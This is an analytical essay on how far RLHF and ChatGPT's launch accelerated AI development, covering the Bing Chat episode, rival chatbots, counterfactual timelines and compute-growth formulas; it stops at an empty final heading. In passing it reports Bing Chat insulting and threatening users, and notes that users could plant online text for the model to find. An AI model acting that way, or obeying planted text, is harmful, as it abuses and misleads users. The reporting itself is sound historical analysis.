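These results are only indirect evidence of why ChatGPT became popular. The experiments used GPT-3, not GPT-3.5, and only 8% of the developers' prompts were for chat. The judges included the contractors who had supplied the training data, although a separate group gave similar judgments. Most importantly, the win rate counts a slight preference the same as a strong one, so a model that wins 73% of comparisons won't necessarily attract many more users.

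### A near-comparison between two models

Two models that OpenAI released to developers in 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, come closer to a natural experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and model-written answers that human reviewers had rated seven out of seven. It trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and reached developers through the same API, so ChatGPT's chat interface can't explain any difference between them.

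Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting that the later model was a real but modest improvement. Another user's experience was less favourable to his case. This user had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in several small Turing tests, but tried ChatGPT on its first day and quickly found it much better at conversation. Since text-davinci-003 came out only two days before ChatGPT, many people encountered both improvements at once and couldn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of conversational training.

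Comparing the two models would understate what human feedback contributed, because OpenAI used human judgments for both. Reviewers chose which answers text-davinci-002 would imitate. Some participants in the thread counted this as a simple form of reinforcement learning, since repeatedly imitating a model's best answers pushes it towards higher ratings. If an RLHF-trained model had written some of those answers, text-davinci-002 would also have gained some of the benefits of RLHF indirectly.

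Other differences between the models could have made RLHF's effect look larger than it was. OpenAI told developers that it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the later model may have had better data. It may also have had more pretraining.

Gwern Branwen objected to the kind of evidence Christiano used. Tests that use ordinary questions measure the average quality of a model's answers, but a large company also has to worry about the worst answers that hostile users can provoke. Two models could score almost equally well on such tests and pose very different risks to a company's reputation.

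### The dispute over Bing Chat

Microsoft provided a possible test of that objection on 7 February 2023, when it launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Within days users were publishing conversations in which Bing Chat insulted or threatened them, and it told a New York Times journalist that it loved him. It sometimes called itself Sydney, Microsoft's codename for it.

In *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Willison drew attention to Branwen's explanation, who suspected that OpenAI had given Microsoft a more advanced model without the RLHF used for ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned it on sample conversations. Bing Chat often got stuck repeating itself, as base models do, while ChatGPT rarely did. When Microsoft publicly described its safety work, it mentioned fine-tuning and filters for harmful text, but not RLHF. Branwen also doubted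 that Microsoft could have built its own RLHF system in the ten weeks since ChatGPT's release.

Habryka called Bing Chat "economically unviable" and thought it supported his side of the argument with Christiano. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. He also offered to bet that if Microsoft tried more supervised training instead, Bing Chat would still fail much more disastrously than ChatGPT.

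A participant in the thread replied that Microsoft had trained Bing Chat badly. Text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA didn't have such a problem with repetition, even though their developers hadn't used RLHF. The InstructGPT results make this explanation plausible, since they show how much a poor choice of training examples can worsen a model's output. Someone else guessed that RLHF helps only modestly with producing good answers but more with avoiding bad ones, in which case Christiano could be right about quality and Habryka about risk.

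#### What has come out since

Branwen was right about the base model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that Bing Chat had been running on an early version of it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush out a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time.

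Bing's chat model probably launched without RLHF, though this is less certain. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said that new chat settings used models with different fine-tuning and RLHF. This suggests that RLHF was part of the fix, as Habryka had predicted, and perhaps that Microsoft hadn't used it before. However, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) reports that, according to OpenAI, Bing's model incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5". That could include RLHF or mean something much vaguer. Microsoft has never published a full account of the training.

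Bing Chat also had problems that ChatGPT didn't. It could search the web, so it sometimes read articles and posts about its own strange behaviour, and users could plant text online for it to find. Parakhin said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and continued the argument instead of answering. Microsoft first tried to fix this by limiting conversations to five exchanges.

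There is a good reason why a model trained only by imitation might go wrong in long conversations. It learns from examples in which every earlier reply was good, so it gets little practice at recovering from a bad one. If one reply is odd, the most natural continuation may be another odd reply. Suppose that each reply has a 2% chance of starting such a slide and that the model never recovers. The chance that a conversation goes wrong is then

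1 − 0.98^n

after n replies, or about 10% after five and 45% after 30. In reinforcement learning the model is judged on replies that it wrote itself, so it can learn to avoid these mistakes. Repeated supervised training can do something similar if people correct the model's own replies.

RLHF didn't always prevent strange behaviour, either. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that OpenAI had tuned its first versions of GPT-4 with all the methods behind its instruction-following models, including reinforcement learning. The results were sometimes amazing, but also unreliable and occasionally "pretty unhinged". OpenAI later mixed in its conversational data, which made sensible behaviour easier to get. So Bing Chat's behaviour may have had as much to do with poor conversational training as with a lack of RLHF.

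"Unviable" also proved too strong. Microsoft kept Bing Chat running with shorter conversations, and a month after the launch it announced that Bing as a whole had passed 100 million daily users, although many of them used only the ordinary search engine. Bing Chat is good evidence that a chatbot released in a hurry without much RLHF can embarrass its owner, but weaker evidence about what OpenAI could have made in 2022 with months of testing and no rival's launch to beat.

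### How OpenAI's staff explained ChatGPT's success

ChatGPT's success surprised the people who built it. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven in early 2023 that OpenAI didn't understand why it had spread so quickly. He said ChatGPT wasn't fundamentally more capable than earlier systems, but that OpenAI had made it helpful, conversational and easy to access. Schulman likewise said that it scored much like its predecessors on standard tests, but was more accessible and better at working out what users wanted.

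Another of its developers, Liam Fedus, said that adding conversations to the training data "had a big positive impact". Patel's interview with Schulman helps to explain why. OpenAI had previously asked its contractors to judge whether a model had completed a piece of text helpfully, which was a vague task. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so they could give more consistent examples and judgments for conversations. Using conversations therefore made RLHF work better, so the contributions of RLHF and conversational data overlap.

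RLHF seems to have helped most with manners and refusals. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT "automatically learned refusal behavior" from people's preferences. Leike said the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged in training and human raters ranked it highly, though nobody had written it into ChatGPT's instructions. This fits Habryka's view that RLHF made it easier to control what a chatbot says, but OpenAI could also have written example refusals by hand.

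Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's fine-tuning service for developers. Schulman said someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have made "something decently close". He didn't think a single round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because a model has trouble matching text it wouldn't naturally produce. He would have had people edit the model's own answers, trained it on the edited versions, and repeated this several times. He thought this could have come "pretty close" to ChatGPT, but would have taken real work.

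He also thought OpenAI could have come fairly close by adding a chat page to another model, presumably text-davinci-003, which it had trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT. That model was good at poetry but worse at getting facts right and recognizing its own limitations. Schulman mostly agrees with Christiano about the likely result, but he is closer to Habryka about the difficulty of getting there by supervised training alone, which Habryka expected to be a "much greater pain".

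#### Whether OpenAI would have used RLHF anyway

Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. For example, he thought Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success and tried RLHF or something equally good. Schulman told Patel that he and his team changed direction after GPT-3, which supports the first part of that claim but doesn't show that he would have thought of using human feedback without the earlier research.

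Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercialization. Habryka wanted to see companies with no connection to Christiano's group develop RLHF. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which used RLHF in September 2022, wouldn't have satisfied him because one of its developers was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind.

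### Later substitutes for RLHF

Researchers have since found cheaper ways to turn a base model into an assistant. In May 2023, a team led by researchers at Meta introduced LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases and those of GPT-4 in 43%.

LIMA supports both Christiano's claim that imitation can work nearly as well and Fedus's point about conversational data. Adding 30 example conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in its conversation tests from 45% to 76%. But LIMA and text-davinci-003 had different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to a fifth of a small set of sensitive prompts, which could have been a serious problem for a free public chatbot with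 millions of users.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford published the same month, keeps the human judgments but drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It gives every answer an implied score:

score = β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how far the new model may move from the starting one. Training adjusts the model so that differences in these scores predict which answer people preferred, much as OpenAI fitted its reward model. If people chose answer A over answer B, the model becomes more likely to write A and less likely to write B, relative to the starting model. Meta used DPO in training its Llama 3 models in 2024 because it was simpler and more stable than full reinforcement learning.

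OpenAI couldn't have used DPO in 2022. Stanford researchers later derived it from the mathematics of RLHF, so without RLHF it might have taken even longer to appear. DPO replaces the reinforcement learning in RLHF but not the human feedback.

In 2024 a team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared the methods more carefully. They found that reinforcement learning beat DPO by up to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 points on general tests. Better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, so the data again mattered more than the algorithm.

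Two studies from 2025 are more favourable to reinforcement learning. One trained models to play a card game and then changed the value of some of the cards. Models trained by reinforcement learning coped better with the new rules, while those trained by imitation got worse. Unlike RLHF, though, this training rewarded correct answers rather than answers that people liked. The other study compared training methods on a summarization task, using the same starting model and the same human preferences. Letting the model write new summaries and learn from their scores worked better than training it only on the original pairs of summaries. The researchers argued that this was because learning to judge an answer is often easier than learning to write a good one.

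These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation and simpler methods, especially in unfamiliar situations, but that those methods can still produce a good assistant. None of the experiments measures how many people would have used a slightly worse chatbot in December 2022, or how investors would have reacted to it.

### Dividing the credit

Even with that information, people could disagree about how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Christiano first objected that effects as large as the one Habryka attributed to ChatGPT would add up to more than the total variation in AI investment. He then corrected himself, because only the variances have to add up.

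A participant in the thread raised a different problem, which arises when causes work only in combination. Suppose two people found a company that neither would have founded alone. Each made a difference equal to the company's whole value, so adding the two differences gives twice that value, even though neither figure is wrong. ChatGPT's base model and chat page may have been like the two founders, since a chat page for a poor model would have interested few people, and most of the public never saw the good model that lacked a chat page.

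Economists sometimes divide credit in such cases with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds to the total when the causes are added one at a time, across all possible orders. The shares always sum to the total.

In an invented example, ChatGPT's total effect is 100 units. The base model and chat page would have produced 80 of them without RLHF, and any other incomplete combination of the three would have produced none.

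| Order of arrival | Base model adds | Chat page adds | RLHF adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, chat page, RLHF | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Chat page, base model, RLHF | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Base model, RLHF, chat page | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| RLHF, base model, chat page | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Chat page, RLHF, base model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, chat page, base model | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 46.7 | 6.7 |

If the base model and chat page would have produced only 20 units without RLHF, RLHF adds 80 units whenever it is added last. Its share rises to 26.7 units, and the other two get 36.7 each.

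RLHF's share can never exceed a third in this example, even if ChatGPT would have failed completely without it. It adds something only when it comes last, which happens in a third of the orders. With n causes and s units produced without RLHF,

RLHF's share = (100 − s) ÷ n

RLHF's share therefore depends on how finely we divide the causes. If we count conversational training, the chat page and the zero price as three separate necessary causes, there are five in all, and RLHF's share falls from 6.7 to 4 units, or from 26.7 to 16.

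The Shapley value is useful for dividing praise or blame, but not for estimating acceleration. For that purpose, RLHF's effect is the impact that would have been lost without it, 100 − s, which is 20 units when s is 80 and 80 units when s is 20. On this measure, Habryka's estimate of at least half requires that a chatbot without RLHF would have had at most half of ChatGPT's impact.

Without RLHF, even a slightly worse chatbot could have had much less impact, because a scandal might have led OpenAI to withdraw it. Suppose a supervised chatbot would have had 90% of ChatGPT's impact if it stayed online, but had a one-in-three chance of being withdrawn almost at once. Its expected impact would be 60% of ChatGPT's, and RLHF would account for the other 40%. Schulman's answers and LIMA's results suggest that the 90% figure is reasonable. Bing Chat is a reason to take the risk of withdrawal seriously,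 although Microsoft had more to lose than OpenAI and still kept it online.

Christiano estimates that ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer. If RLHF accounted for 20–80% of that effect, its share would be 1–6 days at 20% and 6–22 days at 80%. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks gives 11–22 days at 20% and 6–13 weeks at 80%. These figures assume that OpenAI would otherwise have launched a weaker chatbot without RLHF on the same day and never improved it. If it had instead spent a few more months on supervised training, or developed RLHF after a disappointing launch, much of the lost impact would only have been delayed.

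## How soon a rival would have released a similar chatbot

ChatGPT wasn't the first chatbot the public could use. Meta and a startup called Character.AI already had free ones on the web, while Google, its sister company DeepMind, and Anthropic had others that few outsiders could try. Without ChatGPT, the rush of attention would have come only when one of these companies, or OpenAI itself, offered a chatbot that was both useful and easy to access.

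### Chatbots that existed by November 2022

| System | Date | Training | Who could use it | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Announced May 2021 | Text and dialogue, then supervised fine-tuning and safety filters | Invited users of a test app with three set activities, from August 2022 | Best known for an engineer's claim that it was sentient |
| Claude (Anthropic) | First version trained in spring 2022 | RLHF, later with AI feedback | Staff and selected testers | None in public |
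| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | Mostly supervised fine-tuning on conversations, with web search | Anyone in the United States | A few days of news about its odd and offensive answers |
| Character.AI | September 2022 | The company's own language model; method unpublished | Anyone | Hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks |
| Sparrow (DeepMind) | September 2022 | RLHF with 23 written rules, plus web search | Paid study participants | Plausible answers with supporting evidence to 78% of factual questions |
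| Galactica (Meta) | November 2022 | Scientific papers and reference works, without RLHF | Anyone, for three days | Scientists condemned its invented facts, and Meta took it offline |

None of these systems was both as useful and as openly available as ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3 was public, but Yann LeCun said in January 2023 that it was boring because Meta had made it so safe. DeepMind trained Sparrow much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT, but never released it. LaMDA was good at conversation, but it wasn't the kind of assistant that could reorganize a user's code. Schulman told Patel that its published examples were mostly for fun, with the model playing a character.

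Character.AI is the strongest evidence that a free, fluent chatbot was not bound to start a boom. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company after Google declined to release their chatbot, and opened its website almost 11 weeks before ChatGPT's launch. People used it to talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities. It attracted plenty of users for a startup but didn't alarm Google. ChatGPT could also write a letter or fix a program, which made it look like a threat to search engines and office software.

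Claude was probably the closest substitute. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the same account in a podcast interview that NDTV reported in 2026, adding that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race. There is little reason to doubt that the model existed, since Anthropic had published research on a similar assistant in April 2022, although the account flatters the company. It is less clear how the model would have compared with ChatGPT in November 2022, because outsiders had hardly tested it.

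The ability to build a chatbot is a poor guide to when someone would have released one. Schulman said in a later interview that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. Nobody did, because nobody knew exactly what to build. By 2022 several companies knew, but most were unwilling to open a chatbot to everyone.

### Why OpenAI didn't wait for GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, and released it on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because the company already had a much better model. The 30 or 40 friends and relatives who tested ChatGPT had liked it, but none had raved about it.

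"Finished training" seems to refer to the base model, and OpenAI went on tuning and testing the system for months afterwards. In its release announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more reliable, drawing partly on lessons from ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have been later or worse, so Karnofsky's advice to hold its release date fixed is slightly too simple.

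The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November executives changed their minds and told staff to release a chatbot based on the older model within two weeks. Some of them worried that a rival would launch one before GPT-4 was out. They also thought feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one. In *19th February 2023*, Willison (2023) took the story to mean that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged, but the report also gave the feedback as a reason.

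Forbes, quoted in *30th November 2025* (Willison, 2025), described a less orderly process. Altman and his colleagues had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialized products. They brought it back in November, after those products failed to win over OpenAI's own staff and interest in AI surged because of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT then, the products it launched with GPT-4 might have been tools for particular jobs rather than a general-purpose chatbot.

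Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a copy of a Verge article, adds that some employees wanted to wait for GPT-4 or at least for a more polished product. Galactica's recent public failure had made them more nervous. Two of ChatGPT's developers recalled that Schulman had the deciding vote, and that he and Altman both favoured an early release. The decision was evidently close enough that OpenAI could easily have waited.

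### Whether a rival was about to launch

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes a rumour inside OpenAI that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. By her account, Anthropic had no such plan. OpenAI's fear of being upstaged is therefore weak evidence that a rival was only weeks away and that ChatGPT brought the first popular chatbot forward by very little.

The rumour had some basis, because Claude did exist. One forum commenter gave a 30% chance to the theory that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If the theory is right, Anthropic's restraint did little to prevent a race, because the existence of its model was enough to worry a competitor. The theory fits the earlier suggestion that competition from Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, although neither commenter had direct evidence.

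So the fear shows that a rival had the technology, but doesn't show that it was about to release a product. Amodei's account implies that Anthropic would have kept waiting as long as everyone else did. The other companies in the table weren't visibly close to a release either. The closest any of them came to giving a schedule was in January 2023, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Time that the company might open Sparrow for a private trial that year. By then ChatGPT had been out for six weeks, and DeepMind had more reason to hurry.

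### How competitors responded

Four well-known systems came out in the four months after ChatGPT's release. Developers had started work on each system, or on the model behind it, before ChatGPT came out, though people often describe all four as responses to it.

| System | First outside access | Days after ChatGPT | What existed before ChatGPT | What ChatGPT probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
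| Bing Chat | 7 February 2023 | 69 | Earlier chatbot tests and access to GPT-4 | The urgency and scale of the launch |
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 86 | Much of the research | Perhaps the publicity |
| Claude, as a product | 14 March 2023 | 104 | A working assistant | The decision to sell it |
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | 111 | LaMDA | The decision to build a public product quickly |

Microsoft had been testing a Bing chatbot called Sydney, based on older models, since late 2020. Microsoft saw GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and began working out how to use it in search. On 23 November, a week before ChatGPT's release, a user complained on Microsoft's help forum that Sydney had been rude. The project was therefore well under way, but Microsoft may have launched it sooner because of ChatGPT. In early January, the technology site The Information reported that the new Bing would be out by the end of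 March.

Google's response is the clearest example of ChatGPT speeding up a product. Fortune (2023) reported that the launch led to a "code red" at Google. The company also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Quartz adds that Google reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. Google announced Bard on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, and opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain six weeks later. The release came 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, so the team roughly met its deadline.

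Google could move quickly because it already had the model. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, as Nieva, Konrad and Cai note, which made it cheaper to offer to many people. Google had held back mostly out of caution. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said that Google had hesitated because it didn't think the technology was ready for a product, according to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. ChatGPT made waiting look riskier without making LaMDA any more reliable.

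LLaMA was a family of base models that Meta offered to researchers, so it wasn't really a rival chatbot. Brain Drip, an online AI course, presents it as Meta's strategic alternative to competing with ChatGPT directly. But Meta's paper describes about five months of computing on 2,048 chips to develop the models, so the work must have begun by late September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, even if it continued until the day LLaMA was released. ChatGPT could have influenced how Meta presented LLaMA, but it can't have been the reason Meta started the project.

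ChatGPT's influence is more plausible for projects that began later. Meta set up a new group for generative AI products three days after releasing LLaMA. Elon Musk founded xAI in spring 2023. Google merged its two main AI laboratories that April, and the combined laboratory released Gemini in December. These decisions all came when GPT-4 was already public or only weeks away, so they can't be credited entirely to ChatGPT.

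### If OpenAI had waited

If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the next popular chatbot would probably have come out between 10 and 28 weeks after ChatGPT's actual release date.

The early end of this range assumes that Microsoft would have launched Bing Chat on 7 February anyway. It had the model and a good commercial reason to challenge Google, which was much bigger in search. The best single guess is a delay of 15 weeks, based on GPT-4's actual release date, because OpenAI was already aiming for early 2023.

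The late end allows for a slower GPT-4. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have missed 15 weeks of public feedback and might have wanted more private testing instead. Three extra months would have moved the release to the middle of June, 28 weeks after ChatGPT's actual launch. OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how to keep GPT-4 from speeding up competition between AI companies, and they suggested, among other things, delaying it by a further six months. Taking that advice in March would have moved the release to 41 weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI was unlikely to wait that long, since it had put ChatGPT together in two weeks for fear of a rival.

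This range also affects Habryka's estimate. His upper figure of 16 weeks was out of reach with a 15-week delay, but a 28-week delay allows it if the rush makes research about 2.3 times as fast:

28 × (1 − 1 ÷ 2.3) ≈ 16

The weakest assumption here is that GPT-4 would have come with a free chatbot. OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 only to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers on a waiting list. In March 2023 it charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4 ($0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output) as for the model behind the free ChatGPT ($0.002 per 1,000 tokens). A free version of GPT-4 for tens of millions of people would have been very expensive. OpenAI could have put a cheaper model on the same website, but it had already shelved that idea once.

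Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4, according to Business Insider. That suggests OpenAI would have promoted GPT-4 heavily, but it is weak evidence that the public would have responded, since the team had not foreseen ChatGPT's success.

### If OpenAI had never released a chatbot

If OpenAI had instead continued its research and sold its models to developers but never offered its own chatbot, Bing Chat could still have appeared 10 weeks after the date of ChatGPT's actual release, because Microsoft would have had GPT-4. Smaller companies could have used OpenAI's models too. Perplexity, a startup whose chatbot answers questions using web search, launched with one of them on 7 December 2022. That was a week after ChatGPT came out, too soon for Perplexity to have been simply a response to it.

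The first popular chatbot would have come from a true rival only if OpenAI had also stopped its partners and customers from building one with its models. In that case, a delay of roughly 5 to 18 months seems reasonable. Google is the most useful company for estimating this delay because it had a suitable model and a record of how slowly it opened that model to the public.

The early end of the range is 10 May 2023, when Google held its annual developer conference, just over five months after ChatGPT's launch. According to ITPro, press reports had speculated that Bard would come out in May. This date is optimistic because Google was already hurrying by the time it launched Bard, and without ChatGPT it might have given only another limited demonstration.

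The late end of the range is based on Google's pace before the emergency. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and opened the test app 15 months later. If a wider trial had taken another 15 months, it would have started around the beginning of December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. If Google had then needed six months to turn the trial into a product for everyone, the total delay would have been 18 months. A single interval is very little evidence, so the late end could easily be off by half a year or more.

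Each company's caution also matters less than it seems, because only one of them had to give in. Suppose that four companies had suitable chatbots and that each had a 10% chance of releasing its own in any three-month period. The chance that all four would still be waiting after n periods is

(0.9⁴)ⁿ

which falls below one half after about five months and is only 8% after 18 months. If each company's chance is 5%, the halfway point comes after ten months, and there is a 29% chance that nobody has moved after 18. These chances are invented, and the calculation also treats the companies' decisions as independent. They weren't, since Anthropic was waiting partly to avoid provoking the others, and a failure like Galactica's could have made all of them more careful at once.

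Even an 18-month delay is much shorter than the 3–7 years that one commenter guessed for a world without OpenAI. In that world, Anthropic's founders would also have lacked the experience they gained at OpenAI. With OpenAI's research in place, a delay of several years is hard to believe, because Claude and Sparrow already existed in 2022.

### Whether another chatbot would have spread as fast

Both ranges measure the delay to a release, but investors and the public react to a chatbot's success. A slower-growing chatbot would have added more time:

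delay to the rush = delay to the release + extra time the new chatbot takes to catch on

If Google had opened a chatbot nine months after ChatGPT's launch, and it had taken eight months to attract as many users as ChatGPT did in two, the rush would have come 15 months late rather than nine. It might have come sooner, because investors don't need to wait for a particular number of users.

The chatbots that followed ChatGPT grew more slowly. A month after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft counted just over a million people in the preview, a number ChatGPT had passed in five days. Both Bing Chat and Bard had waiting lists, and Bard was at first limited to two countries. However, their growth is a poor guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT, because anyone curious about chatbots could already use it. Without ChatGPT, the first good chatbot would have had no established competitor, and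 Google could have offered one to billions of people through its search engine.

A cautious company might also have withdrawn its chatbot before it could catch on. Meta took Galactica offline after three days, when no competitor was forcing it to continue. Google's advertisement for Bard included a factual mistake about a space telescope. When the press reported the mistake on 8 February, two days after Google announced Bard, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google went ahead anyway, with ChatGPT and Bing Chat already attracting its users. Without that pressure, the same mistake could have delayed Bard by months.

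## Converting extra investment into earlier dates

Habryka and Christiano relied largely on judgment to estimate how many weeks extra investment would shorten AI timelines by. A formula can produce such an estimate if AGI depends mainly on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. That is a big assumption, but it lets us see exactly where the 2023 estimates differ.

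### The simplest conversion

Suppose that companies will build AGI once they can train a model with a fixed amount of effective compute, T. If the largest training run today uses E, and this amount grows steadily, then after t years it will be

E × e^(G × t)

G is the yearly growth in the natural log of effective compute. A G of 0.69 means effective compute doubles every year, and a G of 2.3 means it grows tenfold. AGI arrives after ln(T ÷ E) ÷ G years.

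Now let spending on training be higher by a fraction d from today onwards, and let the extra money buy compute at the usual price. Effective compute is then 1 + d times as large on every future date, which shortens the wait by

acceleration = ln(1 + d) ÷ G

This is the earlier formula for time ahead of schedule, with growth in effective compute replacing growth in investment. T no longer appears, so the formula can be used without knowing how much compute AGI needs.

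If each year training compute grows fivefold and better algorithms get three times as much from each operation, effective compute grows 15-fold and G is ln 15, or about 2.7. The other two columns show slower growth.

| Lasting rise in spending | G = 2.7 | G = 1.6 | G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 1 week |
| 5% | 0.9 weeks | 1.6 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| Doubling | 13 weeks | 23 weeks | 8 months |
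| Tenfold | 10 months | 17 months | 28 months |

Large extra investments bring AGI forward surprisingly little, because the field would soon have reached the same level anyway. How much depends on the field's growth rate just before AGI arrives, not in the year the extra spending starts. If the field has twice as much compute at that point as it otherwise would have, it is ahead by the time compute would have taken to double at that rate.

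### How fast effective compute grows

Newer estimates barely change the middle of the range. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5× a year. Combined with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 4–5× a year, that gives a G of 2.6–2.9, so doubling spending brings dates forward by 12.6–13.7 weeks.

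The figure for algorithms is very uncertain, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year, so a doubling could be worth anywhere from 7 to 17 weeks. Older studies point to slower progress. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, cites findings that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, which means algorithms improve 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, and if training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as it has at the frontier since 2018, a doubling is worth 15–19 weeks.

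All of these rates describe the past. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, forecasts that the effective compute of the largest training run will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year at first, then by 0.4 once companies can no longer devote a bigger share of the world's AI chips to one run. Those rates correspond to a G of 1.6 and 0.9. Davidson deliberately assumed slow algorithmic progress, so his figures may be too low.

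Longer lead times are another, more recent reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push this to around 2035, lowering average growth over the whole period to about 1.5-fold a year.

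### Which assumptions give days and which give months

Christiano guessed in 2023 that a 2–5% rise in AI investment would bring AGI one to two weeks closer. The formula gives 0.4–0.9 weeks at recent growth rates and 1–2.5 weeks if G falls to 1, so his guess is consistent with progress slowing before AGI.

Habryka started from the same rise but thought each extra dollar had 3–5 times the effect of a dollar of ordinary AI investment. That makes the effective rise 6–25%, which would bring dates forward by 1–4 weeks at a G of 2.7 or 3–12 weeks at a G of 1. To reach his estimate of 8–16 weeks, effective spending would have to stay 51–129% higher without the slowdown, or 17–36% higher with it.

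The next table starts from a lasting 5% rise and changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 5% rise that lasts, ordinary mix of projects, G = 2.7 | 0.9 weeks |
| Rise of 2% | 0.4 weeks |
| Rise lasts one year, several years before AGI | From about an hour to a week |
| Each dollar counts 3–5 times as much | 2.7–4.3 weeks |
| Growth slows to G = 1 | 2.5 weeks |
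| Each dollar counts 3–5 times as much, and growth slows | 7–12 weeks |

So most of the disagreement is about what kind of work the money pays for and how fast progress will be when AGI is near. The kind of work could matter even more than Habryka allowed. If a dollar spent on applications contributed nothing to AGI, rather than a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research, the multiplier in the earlier example would be 7–14 instead of 3–5. A 5% rise would then bring AGI forward by 6–10 weeks, even without a slowdown.

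Extra investment does not explain the largest estimates well. One commenter thought OpenAI had brought AGI 3–7 years closer. At a G of 2.7, bringing it even three years closer would take a 3,300-fold rise in spending, so that guess has to depend on discoveries that other organizations would have missed.

#### A rise that lasts one year

Chips wear out and go out of date, and newer purchases soon far exceed them. *GATE* uses a depreciation rate of about 30% a year. Suppose companies buy 5% more computing power than planned in a single year, while the world's stock grows 3.3-fold annually. Three years later, the remaining extra chips make up about 0.04% of the total. If AGI arrives then, the extra chips will have brought it forward by a little over an hour.

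Better algorithms don't wear out. If 5% more money gave researchers 5% more algorithmic progress that year, and they kept the whole lead, the acceleration would be

0.05 × ln 3 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 0.02 years

or about a week. They would probably lose most of the lead, because other researchers would have made many of the same discoveries soon afterwards. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, the effects of a change in research spending settle with a half-life of months. Christiano's figure for a one-year rise, under a week, therefore looks safe.

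#### The same money, sooner

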